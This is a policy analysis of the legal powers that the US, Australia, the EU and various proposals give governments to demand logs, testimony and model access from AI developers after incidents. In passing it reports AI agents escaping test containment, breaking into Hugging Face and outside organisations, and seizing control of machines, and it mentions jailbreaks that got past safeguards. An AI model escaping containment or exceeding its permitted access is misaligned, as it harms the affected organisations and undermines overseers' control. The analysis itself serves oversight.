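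The main reply to Reynolds is that access a developer can withdraw is least reliable when granting it could hurt the developer. Before a release, a company wants to look responsible, and an institute's tests may improve its product. After a serious incident, it has to think about lawsuits, customers and its share of the blame. Ball and Frazier count on the fear of bad headlines to persuade developers to take part, but at that point the same fear could lead a company to share as little as possible. In discussing transparency, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that companies may hesitate to report harm because of their reputations, and may resist disclosing what their models can do because of competition.

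CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a think-tank report otherwise wary of heavy regulation, predicted that voluntary information-sharing with the US government would probably not be enough as companies came to have more to lose from transparency. It recommended that officials prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary measures failed. That advice seems sound, because a government that starts drafting such a plan during a crisis will finish it too late.

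Legal powers would not have fixed everything that went wrong for Britain in September. If Britain had demanded an unreleased model, Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced conflicting demands from the British and American governments, and they would probably have obeyed the American one. But Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, says Labour MP Liam Byrne, according to Constantin. A developer might lose little by giving up early testing, but it would lose significant revenue by leaving the British market.

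Reynolds was also arguing against broader measures than an emergency information power. He was answering calls to slow or regulate frontier AI and to require testing before every release, whereas an emergency power would not affect ordinary releases. His own government had proposed a clause in October that would let it inspect AI companies. A narrow power could leave voluntary testing much as it is, although developers might be less open with AISI if they expected its staff to return as investigators. Giving the power to a separate body would ease that worry, but its investigators would need a way to call on AISI's testers, who know the models best.

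## What can governments compel under laws not written for AI?

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, gives the US president a power broad enough to demand logs, reports and sworn testimony from any American AI developer. That power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. Export-control law contains similar powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, but it seems to have got its information by negotiating. Australia has a power designed for emergencies, but it would not cover most AI developers.

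### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books, premises or property, and take sworn testimony. The president must consider the information necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act.

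The wording of section 705 clearly covers incident reports, logs, evaluation results and testimony. Officials could also use the power to require record-keeping to make companies preserve evidence, if they acted before engineers had wiped any machines. Access to the model is less certain. Officials could argue that weights are "property" and therefore open to inspection, but testing a model means running it, which section 705 does not mention.

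The government does not need to suspect a company before questioning it. In July 2026 the Commerce Department, which holds the power by delegation, could have questioned every frontier developer in the country about the Hugging Face break-in. First, a competent authority would have had to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government would have had to be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already had adequate data. Officials who had drafted their questions in advance could probably have done both within a day.

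Section 705 sets no deadline for answers, so the government would have to set one in each demand. If a developer ignored a subpoena, the government would have to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would do little to deter a large developer, but the risk of prison might deter its executives. No judge has to approve a demand beforehand, so a company's main chance of judicial review comes when it refuses and the government goes to court.

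A developer's best argument there might be that the incident had too little to do with national defence, the purpose of the whole Act. But Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence, and federal guidance on other parts of the Act mentions cyberattacks and catastrophic disasters. It would be easier to fit an AI agent shutting down a power grid under that definition than one stealing test answers from a private company.

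### How Executive Order 14110 used the power

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act to get information about AI models. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while the order was in force, concludes that section 705 of the act was the main legal basis. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. The reports had to cover how the companies trained these models and secured the training, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. By 29 January 2024, the department had begun requiring these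 reports.

The order used an investigative power to create a routine reporting duty. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", whether or not anything had gone wrong. The order required them to describe how they protected their weights, but not to hand over the weights or the logs that an investigator would want after an incident. Still, it showed that a government could demand safety test results without a new statute.

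Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned whether the order was legal. Some said the Act is about production, not restriction, and others said AI was not a national emergency. The memorandum finds both arguments legally dubious. The first seems especially weak against section 705, since requiring a company to answer questions doesn't restrict what it can produce.

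The critics had a better argument from history, because an open-ended duty to report was an unusual use of section 705. The Commerce Department had mostly used the section to survey industries that matter to defence, and each survey described an industry at one moment. It last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners, although Congress expressly added industry studies to the section in 2003.

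An emergency demand would avoid part of this objection because it would be short and concern a particular event. But it would also look more like an investigation of one company than an industry survey, and the order offers little precedent for such an investigation. No court seems to have considered the question. No company had sued when the memorandum appeared, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

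The revocation ended the reporting duty but left section 705 in place. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A stopgap spending bill, whose text is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved that date to 11 December. The bill became law in early September, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate bill would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

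It is unclear whether the president would keep the section 705 powers if the Act lapsed. Section 705 grants them while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but it is itself among the provisions that end on the expiry date. If an incident occurred in the weeks after a lapse, government lawyers would rely on the two extra years, and a developer's lawyers would reply that the clause granting them had expired.

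### The order that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyberdefence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national from using either model without an export licence, even inside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees.

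The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters are fairly common for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter invoked a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence.

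#### What the government knew

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had found a prompting method that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns. The government also had some knowledge of its own, because it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

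The letter did not explain the concern in any detail, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence by that evening, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order made most sense if Fable 5 could now help attackers in ways that other models couldn't. Anthropic later tested this and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

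Officials could have asked for this comparison before issuing the order, and Anthropic would have had strong reason to supply it quickly. It is not clear whether they asked for anything. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House, 2026), four House members asked when the government had first raised its concern with Anthropic, and whether it had requested a voluntary pause or given the company a chance to fix the problem.

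#### What it obtained by negotiating

The "intense" daily talks lasted eighteen days, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

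In return, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on how it releases models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it offered officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with its technical staff working beside the testers. It also promised to quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards) and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them.

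This access is voluntary but backed by a threat. Baran reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. That gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, but it is a clumsy way to get information. If Anthropic were slow to produce logs, officials could threaten to take a product away from its users again, but doing so might cause more harm than the delay. The commitments also bind only Anthropic, so they gave the government no way to get information from OpenAI a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

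#### Whether the law let it demand more

The Commerce Department had legal powers to demand information, although it seems not to have used them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the secretary require American and foreign persons to provide information necessary to carry out the Act. Its *Enforcement* section also lets the secretary demand books, records "and any other information" and subpoena testimony. The department could probably have ordered Anthropic to hand over its test results for Fable 5's safeguards, because they bore directly on whether the model needed a licence.

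But any demand must serve export control. In the earlier example, an AI agent copies a frontier model's weights to a rented server. If the server is in Singapore and the model needs an export licence, the agent has carried out an unlicensed export, and the department can demand records and testimony about it. If the server is instead in Ohio and no foreign national can reach it, there may be no export to investigate, even though the danger is the same.

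The department's ordinary practice is also less forceful than the statute. Under *Producing and inspecting records*, a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, officials ask for the records that exporters must keep and encourage voluntary cooperation first. The bureau's list in *Records to be retained* includes memoranda, correspondence, contracts and financial records. An AI agent's transcripts don't fit easily into that list, so officials seeking them would do better to rely on the statute's phrase "any other information".

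The Act might cover model weights. It allows officials to inspect, search, detain or seize items under export control "in any form", and export rules count software and data as items. Read literally, this gives officials a more direct route to a model than anything in section 705. However, the same provision covers vehicles and other conveyances, which suggests that Congress had in mind goods leaving the country. Using the provision to search or seize a developer's servers would be new, and constitutional limits on searches would apply. The provision would mostly not cover open models, because export rules generally exclude software that anyone can freely download.

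The June order received very little outside review. The department sent a private letter that took effect at once, and the Act exempts most such decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. The House members asked whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. On 3 August, five senators complained in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the two sides had settled the matter out of public view. They asked how an affected company could present technical evidence or appeal. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

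### Laws for critical infrastructure

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 contains a power much closer to an emergency information power. Parliament added it in 2021 for serious cyber incidents and widened it in 2024 to cover other serious incidents. The home affairs minister must first authorise its use, and must be satisfied that:

- an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and has affected or will probably affect a critical infrastructure asset, such as a power station or a major hospital;
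- there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security;
- no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

The head of the Home Affairs department can then issue an information-gathering direction, which orders a company that owns, runs or manages an affected asset to supply particular information by a set time. The information must help officials decide whether to use their other powers under the Act. The direction must be proportionate and technically feasible, and officials must consult the company first unless the delay would defeat the purpose. The minister and the department head can act orally and write their decisions down afterwards, so a direction could go out within hours. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days.

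With a further authorisation, the department can order a company to act, not only to provide information. In a cyber incident, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, can as a last resort enter the company's systems and copy or analyse data, provided the prime minister and the defence minister agree. Investigators could use that power to examine a model on a company's own machines, although Parliament wrote it with ordinary computer systems in mind. Australia's main judicial review statute does not cover these decisions, but a company can challenge them in the higher courts on narrower grounds.

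The Act covers eleven sectors, such as energy, health care and data storage or processing, but AI is not one of them, so whether it applies to an AI developer depends on what else the developer does. A company in the data sector runs a critical asset if it commercially stores or processes data for a government, or business-critical data for another critical infrastructure company. A cloud company with a data centre in Sydney could easily qualify. A developer might also qualify if it ran a model in Australia for a bank and the model handled the bank's business-critical data.

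But the law does not cover assets outside Australia, which probably excludes the American machines where a developer trains and tests its models. If an AI agent attacked Australian hospitals, the department could question the hospitals and their cloud provider within hours. It could learn what the agent had reached and perhaps where the traffic came from. It would probably still need the developer's voluntary cooperation or the US government's help to learn which model was responsible and whether there were copies.

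In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) mainly helps the government obtain reports that companies should already have sent. Once the final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is in effect, companies will have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident to the agency. If CISA has reason to believe that a company has failed to report, it can ask the company for the information directly. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours of asking, it can issue a subpoena, which the attorney general can enforce in court.

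That process takes at least six days from when the company realises what has happened, and longer if CISA does not hear of the incident promptly. It also focuses on the company that suffered the incident. In July that would have been Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the incident publicly. OpenAI's systems were also compromised, so CISA might have been able to use the process on OpenAI as a second victim, but the law does not settle whether a company can be the victim of its own agents.

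### Who would look after the weights?

| Power | From whom | What it can extract | How fast | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Any person, if the inquiry serves the Act | Reports, records, inspection of property, sworn testimony | As soon as officials define the inquiry; slower if the company refuses | A court, if the government seeks to enforce a subpoena |
| Export Control Reform Act | American and foreign persons, on export matters | Records, "any other information", testimony; perhaps controlled items | No fixed wait; the June order took effect at once | Very limited |
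| Australia's information-gathering direction | Companies behind critical infrastructure assets in Australia | Specified information | Possibly hours | Minister's approval first; narrow court review |
| CIRCIA subpoena | Covered companies that have failed to report | Information about the incident | At least six days | A court, if the government seeks to enforce it |

The first two powers are worded broadly enough for an official to argue that they cover access to a model. A developer could dispute this, and a court might need weeks to decide. The government has a much stronger case for obtaining logs and test results, so an official in a hurry would be wise to request those first.

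If the government won the argument over weights, obtaining them would create a security risk. Section 705 lets a company supply a certified copy of its records instead of taking the originals to a government office. That works for paper records, but a true copy of the weights is the complete working model, and a thief could steal it from the government. Section 705 restricts what officials may publish, but neither it nor the Export Control Reform Act specifies what kind of machine may hold such a copy, who may use it or when officials must delete it. Officials could avoid making a copy by inspecting the model on the developer's premises. Section 705 would allow this if a court agreed that weights count as property.

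## What can the European Commission demand from a model developer?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, written answers and access to the model from developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. It does not have to declare a crisis first, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. But the AI Act gives the Commission these powers mainly to check whether developers obey the Act, and the Commission has been slow to use them to investigate an incident. In early December it was still studying replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about hacks that came to light in the summer.

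The Commission acts mainly through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers in escalating order: requesting information, evaluating the model, and requesting that the developer take measures. In an emergency, officials would want to skip steps, and the AI Act lets them skip more than this sequence suggests.

### Documents and written answers

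*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act already requires developers to draw up, including evaluation results. The Commission can also request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Requests for logs or an account of an incident would have to rely on that phrase. They should not be hard to justify, because developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents and protect their models, and the Commission can't tell whether they have done so without knowing what happened.

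A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline for the answer, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. The AI Office may hold formal talks with the developer beforehand, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its tasks.

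Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect a particular company, so it could now send a demand to every frontier developer at once. This would have been the most useful demand to send in July.

The Commission cannot choose who answers a request for information under Article 91. The company's legal representatives or lawyers reply on its behalf, and the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong. An official who doubts the reply cannot use Article 91 to put the same question to an engineer. The Commission's procedural rules also do not provide for interviews or for inspections of a developer's premises. The Commission can inspect premises under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. In December 2025 it used those rules to carry out an unannounced inspection in Ireland in its case against the online retailer Temu, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

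The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the procedural rules for these requests. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Neither the AI Act nor the regulation sets a minimum period for answering a request, so the Commission could ask for a reply within a day. But the period starts only on the next working day, and a developer can ask for an extension if it gives reasons.

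Suppose these rules had applied in July. Hugging Face announced its break-in on Thursday the 16th. If the Commission had written to every frontier developer that day and allowed one day to reply, the answers would have been due by the end of Friday. If it had written on Friday, they would have been due by the end of Monday. On Sunday the 19th, agents took administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines, in a separate intrusion from the one Hugging Face had announced.

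A little-noticed provision in the rules allows for developers to share "real or near real-time information" through a programming interface, and lets the Commission decide how and for how long. In an incident, that could mean a live feed of an agent's logs, which would help officials tell whether an attack was still going on. The rules don't create a separate right to demand a feed, so the Commission would presumably have to justify it as information it needs under Article 91.

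### Access to the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can assess whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks to the EU as a whole, which requires neither an earlier request for information nor a suspected breach. The second ground suits an emergency much better. Under the Act, such an investigation would follow an alert from the scientific panel in particular, but an alert is not required.

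In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office doesn't need the Board's approval, and Article 92 doesn't rule out consulting it by telephone. But the article has no exception for urgent cases, so skipping the consultation would give the developer a reason to object.

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural rules go much further and let the Commission ask for the weights, for access to the machines that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The European rules therefore settle whether authorities can demand this kind of access, which is open to argument under the Defense Production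 Act.

The Commission's decision must specify the means of access, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. The rules forbid other constraints that would materially impede an evaluation, probably including safeguards that stop testers from measuring what a model can do.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' access. This keeps the company from learning what officials are testing, but during an attack it could also hide intruders from the engineers watching for them. The rules allow it only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, and officials should be reluctant to use it on a system that may still be under attack.

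#### Who would do the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally has to publish a call for candidates, but it can use one call to build a standing list for later appointments. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which would be the quickest way to find evaluators during an incident.

These experts must be independent of the developer. The Commission must consider any contracts between an expert and any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared ownership, management or staff. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the rules do not require the Commission to delay the evaluation in the meantime.

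Experts with experience of a developer's systems may not be independent of the developer. The European Commission's list of panel members includes Hjalmar Wijk, who led the METR and Redwood study of OpenAI's agents. Few outsiders know those agents' behaviour better. But the researchers worked at OpenAI's invitation and on terms agreed with the company, so the Commission would have to decide whether that arrangement compromised Wijk's independence.

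### Measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised serious concern. These powers don't give officials information directly, but a developer can offer commitments during talks, which the Commission can then make binding. Those commitments could include regular reports or continued access to the model.

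The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the developer appears to have broken the Act. The rules give the example of keeping a model off the market but do not limit the Commission to it, so the Commission might also order a developer to preserve logs and model versions.

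That would fill an important gap, because Articles 91 and 92 do not require developers to preserve evidence. A company that deleted logs after receiving a request would risk a fine for an incomplete answer, but an engineer who wiped a machine an hour before the request arrived might not have broken any of these rules. An interim order could stop further loss of data only once officials had grounds to think the developer had infringed the Act, which they might not have on the first day of a crisis.

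The Act and the procedural rules allow the Commission to restrict models' access to the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot do this and that its strongest power is to fine. Scannell also said, more plausibly, that a restriction may not matter much if the model remains available on the internet.

The 3% ceiling on fines under Article 101 would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. A developer can be fined even if it has caused no harm. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

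Collecting a fine would take much longer than sending a request for information. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the developer if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. It has five years from the misconduct to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer therefore can't expect to avoid a fine by waiting, but it could withhold an answer during the few days when officials most need it.

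### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents that first tested these powers happened before the Commission had them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before it could compel them to answer.

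The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies, and questions about security went to some developers of the most advanced models. The security questions were general ones that a supervisor might ask in any year. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said they covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside testers, and how they monitor models in use.

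Questions about the incidents themselves followed in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes what officials wanted to know:

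- every instance in which the companies' models had breached containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security.

The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions. Asking about every instance was wise, because a question about the Hugging Face break-in alone might have missed the posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German website. Those posts became public only after outsiders found them.

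On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

A formal investigation would bring a fine closer, but it would not let the Commission demand anything new, because the procedural rules already let it use all its information powers before it opens proceedings. The Commission did not ask about the incidents until October, although OpenAI had gone public about them on 21 July and Article 91 would have allowed the Commission to send its three questions on Monday 3 August, its first working day with the new powers. Some of the reasons for the delay are understandable.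 The office had not used these powers before, the companies were cooperating to some extent, and OpenAI did not publish its technical report until 26 August. Still, the Commission waited about ten weeks longer than the law required, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes wider criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Both companies could argue that the Act did not apply to the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

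OpenAI has a fairly strong argument that its prototype was only a subject of research. It never meant to release the prototype, and its staff did not decide to test it on real systems, since they had tried to keep the agents off the internet. On this view, the break-in may have violated other laws, such as those against hacking, but it did not change the prototype's status as research.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Virkkunen has also said the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach is "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the law would need an update if the exemption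 turned out to cover escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

The Commission's reading would bring the prototype within the Act, but it seems a stretch to say a model has reached the market when no customer can use it. That reading could also leave very little of the exemption, since researchers have to use a model to test it. Bloomberg's sources describe a different approach, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach looks more promising for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, because OpenAI was already selling it. If Europeans could buy it, OpenAI had to assess and reduce its risks, and the model's behaviour in a badly sealed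 test is good evidence of whether OpenAI had.

So far the dispute has affected possible fines more than access to information, because both companies replied to the requests. The Commission can reasonably argue that it needs the facts to decide whether the exemption applies. But a developer facing large lawsuits might reject that argument and answer questions about its products while refusing those about an internal model. Officials would then have to spend the first days of a crisis arguing about the scope of the Act.

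### Whether the powers would work in an emergency

In the earlier example, an AI agent copies a frontier model's weights to a rented server. If the developer sells models in the EU, the Commission could demand the agent's logs by the end of the next working day. It could also demand access to the original model, to find out what a thief could do with the copy. The same would apply to an American developer, which must appoint a representative in the EU.

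But the Commission could not use Article 91 to question a hospital that the copy attacked, or the company that owns the server, unless that company also offered a general-purpose model. It would need national authorities or the police for that, and they might be in another country. In July, an official with only these powers could have learned from OpenAI which agents were responsible, but would have relied on Hugging Face to volunteer what those agents had reached.

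The Commission's powers apply only to developers that serve the EU market, so one that keeps its best model for its own use and sells nothing in Europe is probably out of reach, even if its agents attack European companies. Older models are a temporary gap, because full enforcement for those on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land. If criminals attacked someone with an open model, the Commission could get little from the model's developer beyond test results.

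The AI Office would also need enough people to read what it received. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and OpenAI's agents alone produced more than a thousand very long transcripts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is helping the Commission with the summer's incidents, and the scientific panel can supply experts. But most panel members have other jobs, mainly at universities, and the Act does not require them to be on call.

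Politics could also slow the Commission. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Officials who feared a trade dispute might spend several days on talks before sending a formal demand to an American company. The EU spent months in talks seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. The Commission could now set a deadline for such access, but it would still have to be willing to fine a company that missed it.

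The Commission could prepare for much of this without a new law. It could draft the first day's questions in advance, along with a request that developers keep all relevant logs, and agree with the AI Board on a way to consult it within an hour. It could also choose a few panel members who are willing to work at short notice and check their independence now. Changing the rule that time limits start on the next working day would be harder, because it would mean amending the procedural rules. But an exception for urgent requests would be short, and if an attack began on a Friday, the time limit could start before Monday.

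## What have proposals for dedicated AI crisis powers asked for?

Since early 2025, a researcher, a think tank, two members of Congress, an AI developer and a US state have proposed new powers for dealing with dangerous AI systems. Most focused on getting incident reports faster or on stopping a system, and paid less attention to how officials would find out what was happening. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to an emergency information power, because it would let US officials subpoena documents and testimony. But it would probably not let them test a model whose weights the Act had required a company to preserve.

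### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal for Britain

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on how ready the government was for serious AI incidents. According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the report concluded that the government lacked the powers to step in during a crisis and that existing safeguards relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. TIME reported that the centre wanted officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information, and to restrict public access to their AI models, in an emergency such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

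Neither account describes a deadline, a penalty or a way to appeal, and "information" could mean anything from a one-page notice to complete logs. A statute would have to define the term, since a company's lawyers would read it as narrowly as they could.

Combining the two powers makes sense for a country like Britain. British officials can't easily inspect a data centre in Texas, but a company that wants to keep selling its models in Britain has a reason to answer their questions. TIME suggested that other places with limited jurisdiction could adopt the idea. The threat of losing access to the British market is weaker when the danger comes from an internal model. Restricting the public's access to ChatGPT would not have stopped OpenAI's research prototype, and it would have punished British users who had no part in the incident. The British government has since proposed a clause of its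 own on incidents involving AI agents.

### Notice within 24 hours, logs later

Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a much more detailed design in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. The design is modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a non-expert attack the power grid, and a non-expert used the model in such an attack, the developer would have to report it even if the attack failed.

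Unlike most of the American state definitions, this one applies even if no one has been hurt. It also moves much of the difficult judgement to before the model's release. Ortega contrasts it with a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. On-call engineers with no expert on water systems available might struggle to judge whether an attack on a treatment plant met that test. They could more easily check whether the company had claimed that its model was no use for such an attack.

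Ortega acknowledges that the definition gives developers an incentive to claim as little as possible. A government agency could counter this by reviewing each case before release and insisting on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But then nearly every new jailbreak would weaken a claim slightly, and Ortega doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event counts. The jailbreak behind the June order against Fable 5 would probably have been reportable, even though it gave attackers little they couldn't get from weaker models.

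A developer would have to notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer could call a phone line staffed around the clock or send a short form describing the incident, its effects and the company's response. The agency would then coordinate containment, for instance by warning power companies.

Once the immediate threat was over, the agency could use an "intelligence-gathering" authority to look for the root cause. It could demand documents, technical results, extensive black-box access (sending the model inputs and seeing its outputs), and some white-box access (inspecting its weights and internal activity).

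Ortega illustrates this with an invented attack. A developer discovers that someone has used its model to prepare deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid, and tells the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid. It starts its own investigation 20 days after the report, when it receives the attacker's requests and the model's outputs and written reasoning. Investigators find a new jailbreak in these records, and work out which parts of the attacker's prompt mattered by varying the inputs and looking at the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.

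The delay does little harm in this example, because the developer already knows who the attacker is and what the attacker plans to do. In the earlier example of a copied model, the developer might have to send a notice by day 2 if its case had claimed that the weights were secure. But the threat would last as long as the copy was on someone else's server, so the delay might leave the agency waiting indefinitely for the logs that could help it find the copy.

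Officials could ask a few narrow questions sooner, using the nuclear rules as a model. After the first notice, an American nuclear plant must keep updating its regulator on the emergency, including whether protective measures are working. Ortega describes this rule, but the version for AI has no clear equivalent.

The proposal also does not address some of the difficulties that arose in July. It covers publicly released systems, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal models. It defers open models to later work and specifies no penalty or appeal. It does not mention staff interviews, which American investigators can conduct after an air crash or a nuclear accident.

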